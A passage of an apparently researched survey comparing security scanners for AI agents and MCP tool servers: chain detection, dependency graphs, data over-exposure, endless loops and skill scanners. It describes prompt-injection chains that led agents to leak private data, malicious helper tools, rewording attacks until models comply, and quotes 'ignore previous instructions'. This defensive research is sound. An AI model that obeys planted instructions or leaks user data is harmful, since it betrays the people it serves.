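Zha and colleagues ran four other detectors on the sample and confirmed their findings by the same standard. Semgrep is a general code analyser, and AI-Infra-Guard is a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent that uses a language model. Cisco says its mcp-scanner analyses how data moves between functions and uses a model to assess the resulting evidence. The fourth was SCAN-MCP's own reasoning model, which received the raw code without slices, filters or a graph of tools.

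| Detector | Single-tool findings, confirmed / reported | Chains, confirmed / reported | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 / 141 | 0 / 0 | 19.15% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 / 191 | 0 / 0 | 36.65% |
| mcp-scanner | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0% |
| Model alone | 58 / 118 | 6 / 8 | 50.79% |
| SCAN-MCP | 105 / 130 | 19 / 20 | 82.67% |

Semgrep, AI-Infra-Guard and mcp-scanner found no chains in this test because they were set up to examine one tool at a time. Mcp-scanner also had a low count because it was set up to check whether each tool's code matched its description, and a tool that openly offers to run any command passes that check.

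The model alone found six real chains, all of which SCAN-MCP also found, so a capable model can recognise some chains directly from the code. The model's errors included chains whose tools shared no file or other item. SCAN-MCP's checks should remove such chains.

SCAN-MCP missed more single-tool flaws than one might expect from its precision. It found 22 of the 27 that Semgrep found, but only 27 of AI-Infra-Guard's 70 and 14 of the 58 that the model found when used alone. SCAN-MCP missed the other 44, so the sample contained at least 149 single-tool flaws and SCAN-MCP's recall for them was at most about 70%. A company that wants broad coverage would do better to run more than one scanner, even though most of AI-Infra-Guard's reports were not confirmed.

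### The cost of filtering

The researchers also removed parts of SCAN-MCP one at a time, a procedure called an ablation, and repeated the test on the same servers.

| Version | Single-tool findings, confirmed / reported | Chains, confirmed / reported | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 105 / 130 | 19 / 20 | 82.67% |
| Without slicing | 46 / 215 | 0 / 0 | 21.40% |
| Without filters | 141 / 423 | 27 / 96 | 32.37% |
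| Without links between tools | 105 / 130 | 0 / 0 | 80.77% |

The filters are the checks on code evidence and known patterns of dangerous operations. Without them, SCAN-MCP found everything the complete version found and 44 more real flaws, including eight chains. But it also made 369 more reports, so reviewers would have to test more than eight extra reports, on average, to find each additional confirmed flaw.

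Whether that is worth doing depends on how many servers there are to check. For a company about to give one server access to its payroll, finding another serious chain is worth checking a few extra reports. A marketplace with 10,000 servers would have far more reports to check. If reports increased across the full collection as they did in the sample, the total would rise from 27,123 to about 94,000, and people would have to confirm them by hand. Such a marketplace could use the complete version for routine checks and remove the filters only for servers with especially powerful tools.

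The ablation also gives a rare partial measure of recall. The complete version found 124 (74%) of the 168 flaws that analysts confirmed with the filters off. Its true recall is probably lower, because both versions miss any flaw that depends on a source, sink or link the model didn't recognise.

Removing the links between tools eliminated all the chains but did not change the single-tool results. On this sample, chain analysis therefore added 19 confirmed findings and one unconfirmed report.

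### Chains across servers

SCAN-MCP's graph includes only the tools of a single server. It leaves out the agent's prompts, memory and harness, which graphs of a whole agent program try to include. If the purchasing assistant got its web reader, file reader and message sender from three different servers, SCAN-MCP would analyse each tool separately. The formula gives 1 × 0 = 0 pairs for each server, so the scanner could not report the path that leaks the salary file.

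Zha and colleagues leave chains across servers to future work, because information can pass between servers through files, web requests, prompts or credentials in ways that are hard to reproduce. A single user may have few enough tools to check every pair. Someone with five servers of nine tools each has 45 tools and 1,980 ordered pairs, of which only 360 pair tools on the same server. At SCAN-MCP's measured rate, checking all 1,980 would cost less than a dollar. But the scanner would also need information about which servers the user had installed together and what they shared.

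Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for the three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. Their paper, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (first titled *Mind Your Server*), shows how much scanning each server separately can miss.

A model labelled the tools from their descriptions and lists of inputs, and three reviewers checked the labels. This identified 5,666 potentially risky tools. The researchers then had an agent try to use them, and confirmed at least one of the abilities in 1,062, which is 19% of those identified and 8.7% of all the tools. This suggests that labels based on descriptions exaggerate what tools can do in practice. But some servers needed accounts or complex software that the researchers couldn't set up, so a tool that failed the test may still work for its owner.

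At least one confirmed tool appeared on 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers had all three abilities. For almost every server, a data leak of this kind would need tools from elsewhere. Across the study, 128 servers could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out, which gives about 1.9 million ways to choose a server for each role. This figure counts the combinations users could assemble, most of which will never be installed together.

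Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools, nine of them across servers and one within a single server. They planted hostile instructions in a web page or email, then asked an agent in the code editor Cursor to fetch the page or email with human approval switched off. Nine chains leaked private data at least once in ten trials. Individual chains leaked between zero and eight times, for a total of 36 leaks in 100 trials. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work planner and a music catalogue. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to combine tools with so little in common, a factor that none of SCAN-MCP's gates takes into account.

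The choice of model mattered even more. In a separate test of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. All these models are more than a year old. The test also used only three fixed styles of hostile prompt, so it didn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

### Running whole agents

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner of the same name that combines code analysis with tests of complete agents. The study covered 20 popular open-source agent programs with 998 tools. The scanner starts with tools that can perform a dangerous operation and works backwards to find others that could supply the input. It then writes a request intended to make the agent call the tools in order, checks where the agent departs from the plan, and rewrites the request. Finally, it inserts an attack and changes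 the wording if the model refuses.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the programs, and 302 of the flaws (83%) needed several tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites this result as evidence that combinations of tools often cause vulnerabilities. The share isn't comparable to SCAN-MCP's, where chains made up 19 of 124 confirmed findings (15%), because ChainFuzzer set out to find chains and tested whole agent programs instead of single MCP servers.

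The 365 flaws may also include the same weakness several times. The 20 programs contained only 199 tools with a dangerous final operation, so some of the flaws must end at the same tool. Restricting that tool could remove several flaws at once. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend limits at the final step, such as replacing a tool that accepts any command with one that accepts only fixed commands and checked values.

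These confirmations involve a real model, GPT-5.1, unlike SCAN-MCP's. But ChainFuzzer rewrites its requests to get the agent to follow the planned chain, which raised the share of runs where it did so from 27% to 95%. Changing the wording of the attacks then raised their success rate from 18% to 89%. In 140 of the 365 cases, the attack came from outside content such as a web page, but the tester still wrote the request that started the chain. The results show what an agent can be made to do, and an ordinary user's request would probably trigger many of these chains less often.

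### A helper tool that joins the chain

SCAN-MCP assumes that the server is honest and looks for dangerous uses of its tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead examines tools that an attacker has designed to be called alongside others. For example, a tool for finding financial news may require a company's stock ticker instead of its name, so an attacker can offer a helper tool that converts names to tickers. The agent calls the helper because it seems useful, and the helper can then collect data from the task or return a false ticker. In one test, the helper replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's.

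The researchers built a scanner called Chord that creates such a helper for a given tool, runs an agent with both and checks the result. They tested 66 tools from LangChain and a similar toolkit, LlamaIndex. Chord got agents to call its helper before or after 50 of the tools (76%), collected data related to 48 (73%) and corrupted the input or results of 45 (68%). A tool counted if at least one of five runs succeeded, so these figures don't measure how often an attack would work.

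Defences against prompt injection made little difference. In a follow-up with ten tools, helpers placed before the target collected data in 49% of attempts without a defence and in 50% to 59% across the four defences tested. Li and colleagues explain that such defences look for instructions or output that don't fit the task, but the helper's output fits.

Resistance to hidden instructions may not protect a model from this attack. GPT-4o called helpers placed before the target 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 26% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to stronger models better understanding how the tools relate to each other. However, Chord used GPT-4o to create and refine the helpers, which may have favoured that model, and Llama 4 Scout often failed because it produced invalid tool calls.

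A flaw that Chord reports in the news tool is hard for that tool's developer to fix, since the code may work as intended. Accepting company names directly would remove one reason to call a helper, but an attacker could invent another, such as checking the results for errors. The company that assembles the agent has more control, because it can refuse helpers from unknown suppliers or question why a tool that converts company names also requests the user's location.

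## Mapping dependencies through the model: AgentSecGraph and a detector of endless loops

SCAN-MCP's graph covers only the tools on one server. A dependency graph is meant to cover a whole agent program, including connections that pass through a model. Its nodes are the program's parts, and its links show where control or data can pass from one part to another.

### Links declared in a framework

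Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the loop and connects tools to the model. Suppose the company splits the purchasing assistant into two agents:

```python
office = Agent(name="Office", tools=[read_file, send_message])
reader = Agent(name="Reader", tools=[read_web], handoffs=[office])
```

The `tools` list lets the model call the listed functions later, and `handoffs` lets the first agent pass the task to the second, along with what it has read. Neither line calls a tool, so an ordinary call graph of this code has no arrow from the web reader to the message sender, even though the framework can carry a hostile instruction from one to the other.

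*AgentFlow* presents a tool of the same name that recovers such links from Python source code. It has rules for 143 constructs in five frameworks, and each rule turns a construct into a fact, such as "Reader may hand over to Office". It also traces names back to their definitions to find which tool a variable in the `tools` list stands for. It uses these facts to build three graphs over the same nodes, which show which parts belong to which agent, where control can pass, and where data can pass. Shared memory counts as a data link because one agent can write what another later reads.

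A search of these graphs then finds prompts that could influence a sensitive tool. It reports a prompt, an agent and a tool if the prompt's text can reach the agent, the agent can reach the tool, and the agent can fill in the tool's inputs. The graph includes approval steps, but the search, as the paper defines it, still reports paths to tools that include one.

AgentFlow found such paths in 238 of 5,399 agent projects from GitHub (4.4%). Two reviewers read the code behind 100 of its reports and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but they considered the final operation harmless. Thirteen of these 25 only read local files. Whether that is harmless depends on the rest of the agent, because reading a local file is half of the salary leak in the purchasing assistant. The reviewers also checked 100 agents with powerful tools but no reports, and found that AgentFlow had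 missed a real risk in nine.

Agentic Radar, an open-source scanner, produces a simpler map. According to SplxAI's *Introducing Agentic Radar*, it shows how agents, tools and outside components interact, and lists vulnerabilities in the tools with suggested fixes. For workflows built in n8n, a visual automation program, SplxAI says the scanner reads the connections directly from the workflow file.

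On a sample of 60 projects, Agentic Radar failed on 29 and recovered a median of two links per project. AgentFlow completed 59 and recovered a median of 28, including data links, which Agentic Radar doesn't record. The medians count the links each tool reported, and the paper gives no error rate for those links.

### AgentSecGraph's evidence for each operation

A path to a tool that runs commands is much less worrying if the tool accepts only three fixed commands. Cui's scanner, AgentSecGraph, records this kind of detail. It builds a separate small graph around each sensitive operation in a program.

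The nodes are the operation, the function that contains it, the inputs that might influence it, any trust boundary those inputs cross, any check that might restrict it, and its outside effect. Every link except "contains" has a cautious name, such as "may depend on", "may guard" or "may cause", because the code alone doesn't prove that an attacker could use the path or that a check is strong enough.

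AgentSecGraph summarises each graph in seven entries. For the purchasing assistant's message sender, they might look like this:

| Entry | What it records | Message sender |
|---|---|---|
| Agent relevance | Whether an agent can use this code | The program registers the function as a tool |
| Source | Which outside value might matter | The `recipient` that the model supplies |
| Dependency | Whether that value reaches the operation | `recipient` reaches the call that sends the message |
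| Trust boundary | Whether less trusted data reaches a more powerful function | Text from the model directs the company's account |
| Privilege | What rights the operation has | Unknown from this code |
| Guard | What might restrict the operation | The code compares `recipient` with a list of colleagues |
| External effect | What the operation does outside the program | A message goes out |

To fill in these entries, AgentSecGraph first translates framework code into a common form. Adapters for seven families of frameworks recognise how developers register tools, and record the function behind each tool and the inputs it exposes. The scanner then treats those inputs as values that a model may control.

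The scanner then works backwards from the operation. If the operation uses a variable, the scanner finds where the variable got its value, and repeats this until it reaches a recognised source or can trace no further. If the code overwrites the variable with a fixed value on the way, the dependency ends there. The scanner traces values only near the operation, not through the whole program, and its tracing is weaker for JavaScript and TypeScript than for Python.

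AgentSecGraph starts from predefined categories of sensitive operations, such as running commands, writing files and reading credentials, and adds evidence about each match. Despite the paper's title, *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, it doesn't discover sensitive operations that are missing from its list. If a company's own function for placing orders matches none of the patterns, the scanner builds no graph for it. Cui describes the aim as supplementing such lists, and finding the missing entries remains a separate problem.

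### What the AgentSecGraph tests measured

Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 open-source agent projects with 37,542 source files. It matched 23,866 sensitive operations and produced a graph for every one in about 51 minutes on a laptop. A completed graph may contain very little, however:

| Evidence | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A recognised framework construct | 749 | 3.1% |
| A dependency on a source | 9,821 | 41.2% |
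| A possible guard | 3,075 | 12.9% |
| Privileges | 0 | 0% |

The seven entries also contain less independent information than they seem to. The counts for source, dependency and trust boundary were identical in the results, so Cui treats them as one measurement. The scanner assigns the external effect automatically from the type of operation. Dependencies were easiest to find for file writes (84%) and much harder to find for calls to external tools (11%), the largest category and one central to what agents do.

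The test compared AgentSecGraph's full graph only with two reduced versions of itself, so it doesn't measure how the tool performs against other scanners. Cui took nine cases and listed five facts about each: the operation, its effect, the dependency, the trust boundary, and whether a guard existed. A version that kept only the operation retained 9 of the 45 facts (20%), one that added the effect retained 18 (40%), and the full graph retained 41 (91%). The first two scores follow from the design, since a version that keeps one fact out of five will score 20%. The full graph lost four facts because it can't represent that an operation is unguarded, which a reviewer would particularly want to know.

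Cui reports neither precision nor recall. A list of 344 operations in two projects might have been usable for measuring recall, but reviewers hadn't finished labelling it.

Separately, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 projects. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting discussion with the developers, and 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of protections or limits on their use. These results don't measure AgentSecGraph's precision, because the cases weren't a random sample and the scanner doesn't classify its matches as flaws. But they suggest why the guard entry matters, since a scanner that reported every reachable operation would have raised many false alarms on these 22.

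AgentSecGraph therefore adds local detail to the broader maps. AgentFlow can trace a path from the web reader through two agents to the message sender, and AgentSecGraph can show that the message sender checks its recipient. A scanner that combined the two tools could rank a long list of paths by the protections on each one.

### Twenty possible flows and two real ones

Both kinds of graph are weakest at the model. In ordinary code, a line such as `total = price + tax` shows that the total depends only on `price` and `tax`. Information flow control, an established security technique, relies on such clear dependencies. It attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the labels as the program combines data, and blocks any action whose labels break a rule.

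A model reads its whole context together, and nobody can yet reliably tell which parts shaped a given output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that, for now, the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of every input.

Suppose the purchasing assistant has five inputs in its context and can take four sensitive actions. During one task it sends a single message, which quotes a price from the supplier's list and another from the contract. Only two flows occur, but the analysis has to mark all 5 × 4 = 20 as possible:

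| Input | Send a message | Place an order | Delete a file | Write to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | occurs | possible | possible | possible |
| Contract | occurs | possible | possible | possible |
| Inbox | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Calendar | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Saved notes | possible | possible | possible | possible |

If a scanner reported each flow separately, its precision on this task would be 2/20, or 10%. A rule against sending inbox content outside the company would also block the harmless message, because the message carries the inbox's label.

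The problem grows over time. If the assistant saves a note at the end of the task, the note carries all five labels. A later task that reads only that note and one new web page then has six. Eventually almost everything carries almost every label, and the labels no longer help separate safe actions from dangerous ones. Security researchers call this label explosion.

Comparing the text of inputs and outputs wouldn't solve the problem, because an input can change an output without adding any words to it. For example, a line in the inbox might cause the model to leave the contract price out of the message.

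A developer can reduce the number of flows by splitting the context. For example, one model call could see only the price list and contract and be able only to send messages, while another sees the other three inputs and can take the other three actions. If nothing passes between the two calls, there are 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 11 possible flows instead of 20. But an assistant split this way can't check the calendar before it sends a message.

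### Three proposed remedies

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three research directions, one of which is to replace yes-or-no labels with measures of how much information each output carries about each input. A message that says only whether the contract has expired reveals at most one bit about it, and a policy might allow that message but block one that reveals the whole text.

Measuring those quantities for a model would mean estimating how its outputs vary across many possible inputs. Even a small quantity can be very harmful. For example, whether a named employee is about to lose their job is one bit too. Small releases also add up. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so it contains log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, which an attacker could collect with 14 yes-or-no answers.

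Another approach is to alter or remove an input and measure how the model's actions change. If the assistant sends the same messages with and without the inbox, the inbox probably didn't influence them. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many runs because the model's behaviour varies. A tester who does 100 runs with the full context and 100 with each of the five inputs removed needs 600 runs for one task, and could still easily miss an influence that appears in only 1% of runs.

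Removing inputs one at a time can also mislead. If the same price appears in the contract and the saved notes, removing only one of them leaves the message unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Testing every combination of the five inputs would take 2⁵ = 32 conditions and 3,200 runs. The results would still apply only to the content tested, so they might not hold if a supplier changed the price list.

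The last proposal is to study the model's internals and extract a simpler algorithm that behaves the same way. Ordinary label tracking could then run on that algorithm. This could be the most precise of the three proposals, but the extracted algorithm would have to match the model even on inputs an attacker designed to exploit any difference between them. A company that uses a hosted model usually can't examine the model's internals.

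In the meantime, developers can label larger units, such as whole messages or all text from one website, and allow controlled exceptions. For example, a person might approve the release of one price from a confidential contract. But if an agent needs many exceptions, the people it interrupts may start approving requests without reading them.

### Running the paths with AgentRaft

A scanner can also run the agent and see which data moves. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to determine what to run. It looks for data over-exposure, in which an agent sends an outsider more data than the user wanted, with no attacker involved. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment, and the agent also sends the card number.

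The scanner, also called AgentRaft, links two tools if the output of one could supply an input of the other. It first compares data types, which quickly removes impossible pairs, and then uses a model to check whether each remaining link makes sense. On four test agents with 720 real links, it found 653 and added 42 false ones, for 91% recall and 94% precision.

For each path from private data to an outside recipient, AgentRaft writes requests that should lead the agent along it. It then compares the data sent with what the task required:

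over-exposed data = data sent − (data the user asked to send ∪ data the task needs)

Suppose a contract record contains a product name, a price and a bank account. The user asks the assistant to send an auditor the price, and the auditor needs the product name to make sense of it. If the assistant also sends the bank account, the bank account is over-exposed. Three models vote on which data a task needs, so the result depends partly on their judgement. On the four test agents, AgentRaft reported 319 paths with over-exposure, and people confirmed 295 of them (92%).

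Lin and colleagues then tested five existing agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with the same model and simulated tools. Over-exposure occurred on 759 of the 2,337 paths they followed (32%). On the other 1,578, no run sent an unneeded field, although a cautious static analysis would have had to mark every field as possibly sent. Running the paths therefore reduced the number of suspect paths by about two-thirds. The test can't rule out rare leaks, because each path got only five requests and nobody was trying to cause a leak.

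With the same model, the Claude Code harness over-exposed data in 12% of runs and the Codex harness in 34%. A graph of the tools alone would be identical for both, so it would not show this difference.

AgentSecGraph tries to examine the checks inside each tool's code, which AgentRaft doesn't do. A guard that AgentSecGraph finds could help explain why a path is safe, and AgentRaft's runs can show whether an unguarded path carries too much data in practice.

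### Reasonable steps that never end

Some flaws of composition are easier to analyse because it doesn't matter which input influenced the model. Suppose the purchasing assistant contains this code:

```python
while True:
    reply = model.invoke(history)
    if has_price(reply):
        return reply
    history.append(reply)
    history.append("Please include a price.")
```

The program checks the answer, prompts the model again if the price is missing, and keeps the earlier attempts so that the model has a record of what went wrong. Each step is reasonable, but if the supplier's page says only "price on request", the model may never produce a price, and the loop can continue until someone stops it.

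*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop, defined as a path that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective limit. The term includes loops that could run forever, even if they usually stop after a pass or two.

Ordinary testing can easily miss such a loop. If the model leaves out the price half the time at random, the chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. But with the "price on request" page, every attempt fails for the same reason. An attacker could create such a page without getting the model to break any rule.

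The cost grows faster than the number of passes, because the model rereads the whole history each time. If the history starts with *c* tokens and each pass adds *k*, the model reads

*nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in *n* passes. With *c* = 2,000 and *k* = 1,000, that makes 65,000 tokens after 10 passes and 5.15 million after 100. Ten times as many passes cost about 79 times as much. If each pass also sent the supplier a message, the supplier would receive 100 messages.

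Loops of this kind can be much harder to see than a `while True`. In the open-source project Bisheng, the loop was inside the code that connects the program to a model. It called the model again as long as the model kept returning web search requests, and added each request to the history. A nearby `break` statement ended only an inner loop, though it looked like an exit from the outer one. Other loops have no loop statement, as when two agents can each hand the task back to the other.

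### How IAL-Scan checks for a limit

Hou and colleagues built a static scanner called IAL-Scan to find these loops in Python projects. It supports eight agent frameworks and, like AgentFlow, translates their constructs into a common set of facts. These facts describe what determines whether a loop continues, which calls cost money, what data grows, and which limits and exits exist.

IAL-Scan connects these facts in a graph and searches for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where each node can reach every other. In the price example, the loop leads to the model call, which leads to the growing history, which leads back to the start of the loop. The scanner keeps a group only if the agent can reach it and it contains agent actions, costly calls or growing data. It drops common harmless loops, such as those that read a file page by page.

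It then works out what controls the loop. The `return` in the price example is an exit, but it depends on the model's reply, so IAL-Scan doesn't count it as a limit. Replacing `while True` with `for attempt in range(5)` would add a limit, because the program would stop after five attempts whatever the model replied.

The limit also has to cover the whole repeated path. Suppose an agent may take at most four turns, but an outer loop restarts it whenever a checker rejects its answer. Each restart allows four more turns, so the total has no limit. A limit of five restarts would allow six runs, counting the first, and cap the total at 6 × 4 = 24 turns. A scanner that searched only for settings such as `max_turns` would treat both versions as safe.

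This check avoids label explosion. IAL-Scan can assume that the model's output will always continue the loop, then look for anything else that would stop it. The same caution produces 18 false flows in the earlier example, but it causes few problems here because a well-designed agent should have a limit that works regardless of the model's output.

### Loops in 6,549 projects

IAL-Scan's static analysis of 6,549 agent projects flagged 340 possible endless loops in 264 of them. GPT-5.5 then read the relevant code and removed those that appeared harmless, leaving 74 reports. Reviewers read the code and judged 68 of these reports (91.9%), in 47 projects, to be real, but the paper doesn't describe running the agents to reproduce the loops.

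| Pattern | Reports judged real |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Agents replying to each other with no limit on turns | 14 |
| A cycle in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation and similar feedback | 5 |

One was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template. Much like the price example, it asked the model again whenever the output was empty or malformed, and added a reminder to the history each time.

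Of the 68 loops, 65 could cause runaway costs, and 19 could also fill the model's context. The paper mentions repeated outside actions as a danger but doesn't count them separately, so its results are much stronger evidence for runaway costs than for duplicate orders or messages.

All six false alarms involved real loops with limits that the scanner hadn't detected. One relied on a framework's default limit of three iterations, and another had a counter outside the loop.

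The high precision depends heavily on the model that filters the candidates. Without it, IAL-Scan would have reported 340 candidates, and the 68 loops that reviewers confirmed would have been 20% of them. The static stage gave the same candidates each time, but three runs of the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real loops. Three other models kept between 41 and 54. A team that runs the scanner once could miss several flaws that a second run would report. It could avoid this by reading all the candidates itself, about five for each real loop.

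Hou and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to find loops without the static analysis. As a coding agent with access to each project, it found 50 of the 68 loops and made 140 reports. When it read files one at a time, it found 23 and made 183 reports. These comparisons favour IAL-Scan because they used only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate, and measured success against the loops it had found. The coding agent also had only three minutes per project and hit its time or error limit in 75 of them.

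Reviewers checked the extra reports from these two methods and found seven real loops that IAL-Scan had missed. Its recall on the 264 projects is therefore at most 68/75, or 91%, and may be lower because the paper doesn't describe a review of the 266 candidates that the filter removed. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects by another method.

Hou and colleagues recommend limits on turns, retries, time and the size of the history, and they want frameworks to apply default limits to the whole repeated path. These limits cap the cost, but a loop that places an order on each pass can still place five orders before a limit of five stops it. The ordering tool would also need to check whether the order already exists.

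## False alarms and missed threats: scanners for agent skills

Judging whether a skill is safe to install is harder than checking whether a loop has a limit, because useful skills, like malicious ones, read keys, run commands and send data to outside services. A skill scanner has to tell the two kinds apart, usually before anyone has run the skill.

### How SkillSpector reaches a verdict

SkillSpector is an open-source scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA. Its code page lists 68 patterns it looks for, in 17 categories. Some concern a skill's instructions, such as text hidden in comments, orders never to refuse a request, or a trigger so broad that the agent would load the skill for almost any task. Others concern the scripts, such as calls that run arbitrary code or packages with published flaws. A few rules compare the permissions a skill declares with what its code uses.

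The user can add a language model to these fixed rules. According to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, the model compares a skill's description with what its code appears to do. A rule can detect that a script uploads files, but noticing that a spelling checker has no reason to upload them takes some understanding of the description.

Each finding then earns points:

| Severity | Points | Example |
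|---|---|---|
| Critical | 50 | A password or key flows to the network |
| High | 25 | A comment contains hidden instructions |
| Medium | 10 | A script sends data to an outside address |
| Low | 5 | The skill doesn't fix the version of a package it uses |

SkillSpector adds the points, multiplies the total by 1.3 for executable scripts, and caps the score at 100. A score up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install".

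Suppose the purchasing assistant's owner is considering two skills. One converts currencies, and its script reads the company's key for an exchange-rate service and sends it to that service to log in. This seems to match the critical rule in the table, which gives a score of 50 × 1.3 = 65, or "do not install". The other skill has no scripts, only a hidden instruction to send the supplier contract to a stranger. If two high-severity rules match that instruction, the score is 50, or "caution". SkillSpector's exit code, the number it returns to other programs, is the same for "safe" and "caution", so an installer that relied on it would block the currency converter and allow the malicious skill. NVIDIA advises developers who publish skills to hold back any release with a critical or high finding, whatever its score, until someone fixes or formally accepts the finding.

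The published points may not be the whole calculation. In the sample report on the code page, a skill with two high-severity findings and a script scores 78, but the published points give 65.

Adding up findings also makes large skills look riskier, because they have more text and code for the rules to match. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, for example, YARA, a general tool that matches files against signatures, raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

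### Workloft's trial on its own skills

*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes a small trial at Workloft, a consultancy. In September 2026, Churchill ran SkillSpector, without the model, on 53 installed skills. Workloft had written six, and the other 47 came bundled with tools it used every day.

In the note's breakdown, SkillSpector rated 15 skills safe, 23 caution and 15 "do not install", for a total of 53. The last two groups add up to 38 flagged skills, so the headline figure of 39 is probably a slip. Workloft's six skills all passed, so SkillSpector flagged 38 of the 47 bundled ones (81%).

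Nearly all of the 15 rejected skills were official plugins from the tools' vendors. One had a high-severity finding for prompt injection because of a line warning the agent that a folder might have a name like "ignore previous instructions", and that it should treat such a name only as a label. The rule matched the example inside the warning. A safeguard often has to quote or describe the attack it guards against, so the two can share most of their words, and a text pattern can't represent who is telling whom to do what.

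Another plugin was flagged for data theft because its evaluation scripts read environment variables, where programs often keep keys, and started other programs. The rule had correctly detected what the code did, but there was a good reason for it. A comparison of scanners on ramimac.me calls this a "benign true positive". For the comparison, an AI agent reviewed the five skills that each of eight scanners rated most severe, 40 results in all. It classed 31 as benign true positives, nine as plain mistakes and none as malicious.

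The maintainers of a large library of skills for researchers had the same problem. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that some scanner rules for data theft repeatedly flag a skill for reading its own key and calling its own service, much as the currency converter does. But a similar rule found a real issue that the maintainers had to fix, so they couldn't switch off every rule of this kind.

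Churchill treats all 15 rejections as false alarms, but he describes only two findings in detail, and an official plugin can contain a real weakness. He also concludes that the scanner has high recall, which his trial couldn't measure because none of the 53 skills was known to be malicious.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reported the opposite failure in June. A harmless test skill from the security firm AIR passed every scanner the firm tried and, by the firm's own count, reached about 26,000 agents. One test skill and one company's plugins are enough to show that both kinds of error happen, but too few to show how often.

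### Why most alarms can be wrong

Rare threats lower a skill scanner's precision just as rare flaws lower a code scanner's. Suppose 50 of 1,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them and flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct. For 90% of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, the scanner could flag no more than 5 of the 950 harmless skills, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. The scan is still informative, since a flagged skill has a 32% chance of being malicious and a cleared one has a 0.6% chance.

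Nobody knows how many skills are malicious. NVIDIA cites research in which 5.2% of skills showed likely malicious intent. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, classified only 0.3% of its skills as malicious in its automated review. If 0.3% is the true rate, fewer than 3% of the alarms from the same imaginary scanner would be correct.

*SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on 150 malicious skills and 1,500 harmless ones. At its best setting, the static scanner SkillScanner flagged 261 of the harmless skills (17.4%). Its published accuracy score implies that it found about 71 of the malicious ones, so about 21% of its alarms were correct. Another scanner, ClawVet, found roughly 134 malicious skills but also flagged 756 harmless ones, so about 15% of its alarms were correct. The researchers used the correct answers to choose each scanner's setting, so a user would probably get worse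 results.

### How often scanners agree

A buyer who runs several scanners may find that they share few alarms. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub: SkillSpector, VirusTotal (a service that passes files to about 70 antivirus engines) and a set of static rules. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but all three flagged only 468. For 82% of the flagged skills, only one scanner raised an alarm.

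The scanners' alarms overlapped little partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than the others, 48.7% of the total compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the static rules. Even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did, the two would have shared only 16% of their combined alarms, and they actually shared 9%. This doesn't explain the low overlap between VirusTotal and the static rules, which flagged similar numbers of skills but shared only 6.5% of their alarms.

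These two also look for different things, as do VirusTotal and SkillSpector. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review labeled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 it labeled suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, explain that antivirus engines examine bundled files, while SkillSpector mainly assesses instructions and declared abilities. The review's labels can't show which scanner is right, though, because they come from a language model that receives the scanners' results as input.

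Using more scanners doesn't necessarily produce more agreement. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, and all five flagged the same 33.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three ClawHub scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers assessed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if they found a definite reason for a person to look further, which is a lower standard than judging it malicious.

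| Scanner | Alarms the reviewers agreed with | Reviewers' concerns that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 67% | 61% |
| Static rules | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

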